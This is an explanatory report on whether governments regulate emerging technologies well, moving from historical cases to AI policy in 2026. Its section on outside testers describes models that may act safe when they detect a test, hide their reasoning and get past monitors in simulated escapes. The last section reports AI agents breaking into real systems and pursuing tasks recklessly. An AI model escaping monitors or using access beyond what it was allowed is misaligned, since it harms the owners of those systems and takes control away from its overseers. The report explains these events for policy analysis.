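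The pause was also short, lasting about seven months, and no company lost a product because of it. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), many of the original organisers met again in 2000 and agreed that the model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had become so strong. Blue and Hogan also object that meetings like Asilomar let experts decide which questions count. For example, the 1975 meeting left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

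Nobody knows how well the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would prevent half the harm if each outbreak gave people a stomach ache, but if the first outbreak destroyed civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than the scientists had believed. Several organisers also noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

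So Asilomar is evidence for having researchers warn of risks and draft the first rules, especially when someone else can enforce them. It is much weaker evidence for letting competing companies police themselves.

### Nuclear power

Some critics thought that NIH should not regulate research it also paid for. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest until 1975, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors. But the government made binding rules without waiting for public alarm. A 1954 law required companies to get a licence before building a reactor.

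Public opposition to nuclear power grew well before the famous accidents. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in West Germany, and the utility never built it. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, against opening a plant that was already finished.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. On average, people nearby received about as much radiation as they would from a chest X-ray, and later studies have found no clear effect on their health. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already hurt the American reactor industry before the accident, though many people blame the accident for ending the construction boom. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

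But the public had reason to distrust the industry. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer wrote memos about it, but their warning never reached Three Mile Island. After the accident, the regulator tightened its rules and the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) treats the institute as a success for self-regulation. Each company knew that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, and a federal regulator backed the institute.

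The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was far worse. Soviet officials knew the reactor's design had a dangerous flaw but had not properly warned the operators. Soviet citizens had little chance to object. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Estimates that include the rest of Europe reach the tens of thousands.

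Countries responded differently to nuclear accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its reactors. France kept the dozens of reactors it had built to reduce its dependence on imported oil. Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and shut the last three in 2023.

Coal has been much deadlier than nuclear power. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, compared with fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. A country that closes reactors and burns more coal instead therefore probably loses lives. But strict rules may partly explain why nuclear power has killed so few people, so these figures do not show that the rules were unnecessary.

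### Genetically modified crops

In 1990, European governments required approval for the release of genetically modified organisms, before any such crop was on sale there. The United States had decided in 1986 that its existing laws were enough, and in 1992 its food regulator said most genetically modified foods would need no special approval. Europe and the United States had therefore chosen different policies before most shoppers had thought about the subject.

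At first European shoppers were not especially hostile to genetically modified food. From 1996 British supermarkets sold a tomato purée clearly labelled as genetically modified, and it sold well because it was cheaper. But in March that year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Later in 1996 American soya arrived with modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified ones.

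As opposition grew, supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own products, while Tony Blair's government still supported the technology. In June 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union approved no more modified crops until 2004. Americans kept eating modified soya, often without knowing it, because no federal law required a label until 2022. They also had not just been through a scandal like the one over beef.

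In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that genetically modified foods were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers. European rules were therefore stricter than the known health risks warranted, though health was not the only concern. Berg pointed out that countries that ban modified foods still accept medicines made with the same techniques. One likely reason is that patients can see how a medicine benefits them, while the early crops mainly helped farmers.

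### Car safety

Cars had killed more than 1.5 million Americans by 1966, but for decades few people demanded safer ones. Carmakers, police and safety campaigns mostly blamed drivers. A few doctors and engineers saw that better design could save people even when drivers made mistakes. In the 1930s Claire Straith, a plastic surgeon in Detroit who repaired the faces of crash victims, was already urging carmakers to pad their dashboards.

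Congress began holding hearings on car safety in 1956 but did not set safety standards for all new cars until 1966. In November 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the industry of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to look into his private life, and in March 1966 its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee on television. After the scandal the public had a company to blame, and that summer both houses passed a safety law with no votes against it.

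The law did a great deal of good. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than three quarters since 1966, though better roads, better medical care and less drunk driving also helped. The federal safety agency estimated in 2015 that safer vehicle technology, most of all the seat belt, had saved more than 600,000 American lives since 1960.

The public did not always want to be protected. The government made carmakers fit most 1974 models with a device that stopped the car from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress abolished the requirement within about a year.

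### Why public fear and expert estimates diverge

It seems odd that people fear nuclear reactors more than cars. The psychologist Paul Slovic tried to explain this in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 paper in *Science*. He reported how several groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, put nuclear power first. Experts put it 20th and ranked motor vehicles first.

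The experts' answers closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year. In earlier surveys by Slovic and his colleagues, non-experts estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year but thought a disaster could kill enormous numbers, so they were not simply wrong about annual deaths.

Slovic found that people's views of a hazard depended mostly on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and imposed on people without their consent. Unfamiliarity is high when a danger is new, invisible or slow to appear. Nuclear power scored high on both, while genetic engineering scored especially high on unfamiliarity. Cars are familiar, drivers feel in control of them, and a crash rarely kills more than a few people. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

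This also helps explain why Three Mile Island mattered so much. People can take a small accident with an unfamiliar technology as a sign that worse accidents are coming, whereas they learn nothing new from another car crash. Slovic thought experts should take such fears seriously, because a count of deaths leaves out who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. A short safety record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that dread and unfamiliarity explain individual opinions much less well than they explain the average opinion of a group.

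Slovic's work suggests that the public will fear AI more than a count of past deaths would justify, because AI is new, hard for outsiders to inspect and possibly catastrophic. But past deaths are little evidence of whether people could lose control of a future system, so the count cannot show that the public is wrong.

### Whether governments follow the public

Governments both follow public opinion and lead it. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied changes in American opinion from 1935 to 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time. But in 2014 Page and Martin Gilens examined about 1,800 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own once they accounted for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Officials may therefore often do what the public wants because powerful groups want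 it too.

The four cases are similarly mixed. Austrian and Italian voters overruled their governments on nuclear power, while France built its reactors without asking voters. European governments were already regulating genetically modified crops when shoppers objected, and then made the rules much stricter.

| Case | Who took alarm first | Who pressed for stricter rules | Time until a binding rule | Harm later measured |
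|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | Scientists, in 1971 | Activists, Cambridge officials, some in Congress | 5 years for NIH-funded work; no federal law | None documented |
| Nuclear power, US | Government and its scientists | Local residents and environmental groups | Licensing came before commercial reactors | Very few deaths from radiation |
| Modified crops, Europe | Governments, then shoppers | Shoppers, campaigners and some governments | Approval rules came before sales | No added health risk found |
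| Cars, US | A few doctors and engineers, by the 1930s | Nader and some in Congress | About 30 years | More than 1.5 million deaths by 1966 |

Public anger led the government to correct its neglect of safety after Three Mile Island, and it did the same for cars in 1966, after Nader had made car safety a scandal. Cambridge residents also closed a gap in the NIH guidelines, which did not bind privately funded work. The public pushed governments too far on genetically modified food and probably on some reactor closures. Car safety before the 1960s is the clearest case in which neither the public nor the government acted, and cars were by far the deadliest of the four technologies in the United States.

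The harm that people later measured is not a fair test of every precaution, though. Suppose that in 1975 there had been a 1% chance that recombinant DNA would cause an epidemic costing $100 billion. These figures are invented. Rules that halved the chance would have been worth

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million,

even though there was a 99% chance that no epidemic would have happened anyway and the rules would later look like a waste.

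It may matter more whether a government can change a rule when the evidence changes. From 1978 the NIH guidelines included a procedure for revising them, which NIH used repeatedly as fears faded. Europe kept its restrictions on modified crops for much longer after the evidence stopped supporting them. If a rule is easy to revise, an industry can press officials to loosen it too soon, but the scientists who wanted looser rules in the 1970s could point to years of uneventful experiments.

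## Whether officials have the knowledge, staff and motives to act well

The National Institutes of Health could revise its rules on recombinant DNA sensibly because its staff understood the experiments and it could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. Officials responsible for AI have less evidence and must deal with much richer companies. They need sound judgment about uncertain dangers, staff who can examine a model, and a reason to act on what those staff find.

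### How officials reason in experiments

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared the answers of sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with those of ordinary citizens on the kind of puzzles psychologists usually give to students. One puzzle offered a choice between two programmes against a disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41% of 154 politicians chose the gamble when the question described the results as gains, and 80% when it described them as losses. Among citizens the shares were 36% and 71%. The share choosing the gamble was therefore 39 percentage points higher under the loss wording among politicians, and 35 points higher among citizens.

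In another task, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and had got back less than it expected. Officials wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Of 382 politicians, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more inclined than citizens to keep spending on a failing program because of the money already spent.

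That conclusion may be a little too strong. If past losses were the reason for the votes, a bigger loss should have increased support for the programme, but 86% of politicians backed it when it was $50 million short and 81% when it was $200 million short. Some of the gap may exist only because politicians like loan programmes more than voters do. The researchers kept their conclusion after running an analysis that accounted for politicians' policy preferences.

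Politicians also stuck more firmly than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one. The United States has no federal safety law for frontier AI, so this habit would favour doing nothing there, though it would also help to protect a law once one passed.

The experiments give little support to the common accusation that politicians think only about the next election. On average, politicians and citizens wanted nearly the same return for waiting two years. Telling politicians that an election was close did not significantly change their patience or their votes on the loans. However, they were only imagining an election, and a real one may affect them more.

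Civil servants prepare much of the evidence that politicians see, and they misread it too. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed 2,878 staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. They showed each person a table of results and asked which conclusion it supported. The results were labelled as a trial of a skin cream for some people, and the same numbers were labelled as a study of whether a higher minimum wage helped the poor for others.

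Comparing the raw counts in the tables gave the wrong answer. In an invented example, 200 of 300 patients who used a cream got better, as did 80 of 100 who did not use it. More users than non-users recovered, but only 67% of users did, compared with 80% of non-users, so the cream seems to make things worse. In the survey, 65% of the staff read the skin cream table correctly and only 45% read the minimum wage table correctly, which is worse than guessing.

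The two descriptions differed in more than politics, since one was of an experiment on patients and the other of a comparison between districts. But people's errors also followed their opinions. Those who most wanted equal incomes were about 6 points less likely than neutral colleagues to recognise a result showing that the minimum wage hurt the poor, and those who most favoured unequal incomes were about 7 points less likely to recognise the opposite result. Their errors on the skin cream table showed no such pattern.

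Officials may also be too sure of what they know. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, questioned 400 policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, mostly at development banks' workshops and headquarters. In the main experiment, each person estimated how far a programme would raise school enrolment, saw new results, and estimated again. A perfectly rational person would use Bayes' rule:

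new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate),

where k = (variance of the old belief) ÷ (variance of the old belief + variance of the study's result).

Suppose an official expects a programme to produce a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds a gain of 5. If the study's standard error is also 1, the official should move halfway towards its result, to 4. If the standard error is 2, the official should move only a fifth of the way, to 3.4. The people in the experiment did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results, and they gave more weight to good news than to bad. Together, these habits could make them expect almost 10% more from a programme than a rational person with the same starting beliefs would, and make their range of uncertainty 31% too narrow.

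Policymakers did not show significantly larger biases than researchers. They did start with higher hopes and more confidence, although they knew less about the programmes.

On this evidence, officials reason about as badly as other people. They are somewhat worse at abandoning a policy and admitting uncertainty, but not clearly worse at weighing risks or learning from results. None of these experiments tested AI executives, and the results give no reason to think that experts are immune to these errors. The experiments therefore justify distrusting anyone's unaided judgment about AI, but give little reason to prefer a company's judgment to a government's.

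Some of the errors are also fairly easy to reduce. When Banuri and colleagues had 78 British aid officials discuss the questions in pairs, accuracy on the tables rose by 12%, though they were also seeing the question for the second time. The World Bank reported that discussion also removed the tendency to keep spending on a failing project because of money already spent. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording. Vivalt and Coville found that people gave more weight to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval. They also cite experiments by Jonas Hjort and colleagues in which mayors valued evidence about what worked.

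Officials can't weigh evidence about AI unless someone gets them to look at it. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes how Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information and some only described the think tank. The stories worked as well as the expert information at getting offices to click on links and sign up for a webinar.

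This is encouraging for anyone who fears that AI is too technical for legislators, but a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a misleading story might work as well as a true one. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows how widely a story can spread. The policy adviser Sam Silverman said in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* that it was the first time most politicians had heard from an AI researcher.

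### Who saw AI progress coming

Officials also have to guess how quickly AI will improve, because a law takes years to write. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The general public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

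Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

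Other forecasts were good. Most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a hard mathematics test at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best models scored 40.7%. The clear failure was on hacking, which worries officials more than mathematics does. Models beat the median forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

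Todd did not score policymakers, so nobody knows how they would have compared. But a minister who asked independent experts would have prepared for slower progress than occurred. The more accurate forecasters ran the companies that the minister might have to regulate, and they had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress whether or not they believed it. Their record also covers only eighteen months, and they would have been wrong if AI had stalled. Even if they are good at predicting what AI can do, they may be wrong about how dangerous it is.

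Officials can avoid part of this problem by tying rules to what models can do instead of to a date. They would then need to measure those capabilities.

### The government's own experts

The American government's testers work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, which equals the centre's annual budget roughly every 80 minutes.

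The comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs far less than building one. But the centre's supporters in Congress also think it has too little money. Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law would give it $20 million a year, and in FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* he said it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte that people who can test AI could easily earn more in industry. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". That could bring in skilled people quickly, but those who expect to return to a company would have a reason not to offend it.

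The centre lacks authority more than skill, because no official or company has to listen to its staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once hoped that economic incentives would drive much of the work of keeping AI under control. The centre had apparently tested one of Anthropic's newest models only days before the Commerce Department blocked them in June. The tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

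Politics has also affected the centre's staffing. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic and the administration disliked the company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the head of the centre's parent office took over temporarily. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre money and attention.

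Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, but it is better off than the American centre in most other ways. Transformer estimates that it has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press puts the budget at about eight times as large. OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found in their mid-2026 models, but none found by the American centre. The institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. An institute can therefore have influence without legal authority if its government listens to it.

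The EU AI Office has the legal authority that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from companies, evaluate their models and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or nearly $2 billion for a company with a turnover of $65 billion. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on other things, such as promoting European AI.

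| Body | Money per year | Staff | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | $10 million | Less than a third of the British institute's | None | Unreleased models from five companies, by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $60–80 million | More than three times the US centre's | None | By agreement |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | Can demand information, restrict models and seek fines | By legal right |
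| Anthropic | About $65 billion in revenue | Thousands | Can stop its own models | Complete, for its own models |

### What outside testers can and cannot check

Testers can ask a model to break into a practice network or to help with dangerous biology, and they can try to persuade it to ignore its safeguards. If the model does something dangerous, they know it can, but a safe response is weaker evidence that it can't, because they may have asked badly or stopped too soon.

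Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment once in every 10,000 tasks. If testers run 1,000 tasks, the chance that they never see it happen is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

They would probably pass the model. A company that then gave it a million tasks a day could expect about 100 attempts daily. Testers are more likely to catch this if they choose tasks likely to make the model misbehave, but they have to guess which tasks those are.

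A model might also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it. Testers can look for this by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what it shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

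More money for government testers would not remove this difficulty. Companies face it too, although their staff can also study how a model was trained and observe it in use for months. To catch something like the Hugging Face break-in, officials would need access to a company's internal work as well as its finished models.

### Election money in 2026

An official who understands the danger may still have reasons to ignore it. In the 2026 congressional elections, two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent heavily to support opposing AI policies. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Half of the $80 million its main group had raised came from Anthropic,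 according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, elected | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker with a lower total of $79 million, but it counts only House and Senate races.

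Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks because the group mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. Using election filings, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet on a close race was Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost despite the $4.8 million that two linked groups spent on her.

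The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may not have gained a vote in Congress. Its spending could still have frightened other politicians, but it also angered the group's opponents. Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

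The advertisements were seldom about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), a Montana Republican described losing a primary by 30 points after an AI-funded group spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent. Advertising like this can help a friendly candidate without changing anyone's mind about AI, so a new member of Congress can learn little from winning about what voters want done.

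The money does not guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the ads, called for federal guardrails.

But the industry doesn't need a majority in Congress to block a bill. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes, and then avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it at any of these points. A few grateful or nervous senators could help Leading the Future more than 41 winners in the House. Companies also lobby directly. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and others publicly welcome sensible rules but have at times privately warned against ones they consider too burdensome.

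### What would show that money changed a vote

Comparing the donations legislators receive with the votes they cast proves very little, because donors give to people who already agree with them. To show that money changed a vote, a researcher would have to estimate how the legislator would have voted without it.

One way to estimate how many votes money changes is to compare legislators who received it with similar legislators who didn't. Suppose 12 of 20 legislators support a strict AI bill, but only 8 vote for it after all 20 receive money from an opponent of the bill. If support also fell from 12 to 10 among 20 similar legislators who received no money, the best estimate is that the money changed two votes and something else probably accounts for the other two. The comparison would be more convincing if the legislators had stated their positions in writing beforehand and changed them soon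 after the money arrived.

Even this method could miss a real effect. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might stop talking about AI out of fear, even if no one spent money on that legislator's own race. In the example, that legislator would be in the group that got no help, so the two groups would look more alike and some of the money's influence would be hidden. Many bills also die in committee without a recorded vote.

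Experiments can measure some of the earlier steps. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when the group revealed that the visitors were donors. This is good evidence that donations help people get meetings with senior officials. It doesn't show whether those meetings change votes, and there has not yet been a vote on a frontier safety law to study.

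### Markets, China and survival

The stock market may influence officials more than donations do. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that by late 2025 AI had become a major driver of American share prices and the chipmaker Nvidia was worth $5 trillion. If a new law made Nvidia's shares fall by 10%, investors would lose $500 billion, more than 6,000 times what the tracker found AI groups had spent on races for Congress. Many of those investors are voters with pensions. A president could therefore avoid strict rules for fear of a crash, even if nobody lobbied. That fear is not corrupt and may be justified, but it would make a government slower to act as the industry grew.

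Fear of China has the same effect, because each government in a race has a reason to hurry even when it sees the danger. President Trump has warned that burdensome rules could make the United States lose its lead. Voters seem to care less about this than officials do. After the election, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said that "beat China" had not resonated in places where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

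On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear opposing voters more than they fear AI money. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Officials' wish to stay alive also gives them less reason to act than it might seem. Suppose a senator believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that one more vote for a bill would lower this to 9.99%. Voting for it would then improve the senator's own chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. If the vote also raised the chance of losing the next election by 5 percentage points, a selfish senator would vote for the bill only if they valued their life at more than 500 times their seat. Many people do value their lives that highly, but most senators probably put the danger well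 below 10%.

Officials' beliefs are also easy to sway. Senator Ted Cruz called the warnings "scary stuff" on television in September, and around the same time he shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with groups that fund liberal causes.

For most politicians, keeping office is probably the stronger motive, and since the 2026 elections it has given them a reason to act on AI. But much of voters' anger was about data centres and jobs. A politician can satisfy those voters by blocking a data centre without restricting the models that run in the others.

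## Whether warnings about AI have led governments to act

Governments have had serious warnings about AI since 2023, many of them from the people who build it. As the warnings grew worse, American officials responded faster, but most of the measures they produced were voluntary, and by 5 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety. If leaders act once they see a danger, their responses should have become firmer as well as faster.

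### From the pause letter to the state laws

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no major lab stopped.

Governments responded that autumn. On 30 October President Biden signed his executive order, which made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that AI could do catastrophic harm. Their declaration committed them to little beyond more talks and research. Biden's order bound companies, but Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The revocation ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect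 the results of companies' attempts to make their own models misbehave. Hendrix (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Biden's officials had designed such tools to find the kind of danger that alarmed Trump's officials in 2026.

In a 2024 report, a bipartisan group of US senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but according to the Associated Press, little came of it.

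States went further. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three, describes them as transparency laws and says it is time to go beyond them.

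Meanwhile, the federal Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Few warnings could be better, because the evidence came from the developer and came before the damage.

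The White House's response became weaker with each draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early, unsigned version would have required government vetting of models before release. By May the plan was for companies to share models voluntarily for up to 90 days. Lee (2026) recounts in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony after objections from Silicon Valley. The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum to 30 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, who had lobbied against the earlier draft, called this change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

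The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But it required several government agencies to start strengthening federal computer systems within 30 days, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Such defences are close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They are a sensible response to a model that is good at hacking, but would help less with a model that its developer could not control.

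Officials finished the rules for the voluntary review in early August. More than a month later they still had not published them, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not tell what companies had agreed to.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

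Amazon had told the government about a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version meant for the public. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after working closely with the company for two weeks, according to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

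This is the clearest case of the American government forcing a frontier company to act on a danger. It could move quickly because it already had the legal power. It is less clear that it used the power well. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the decision "baffling", because the administration was cutting off allies from the models while making it easier to sell advanced chips to China. Some of those allies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, concluded that a country that depends on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight".

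### The summer break-ins

Most warnings had been about what AI might do until the summer of 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real computer systems. California alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that some of their models had entered companies' systems.

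Members of the House introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, however, grew out of a 269-page draft published on 4 June, before anyone knew about the Hugging Face incident.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the break-in. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and ran on an unreleased model. Trump's voluntary review, which takes place shortly before a company shares a model with outsiders, would have come too late.

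On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. They wanted to make sure that slowing down would be possible later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). His statement was not quite a refusal, because tools for pacing AI are not regulation, but it makes the US less likely to lead such an effort.

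### September in Washington

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September caused more alarm than the break-ins had. Within days, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown that weekend.

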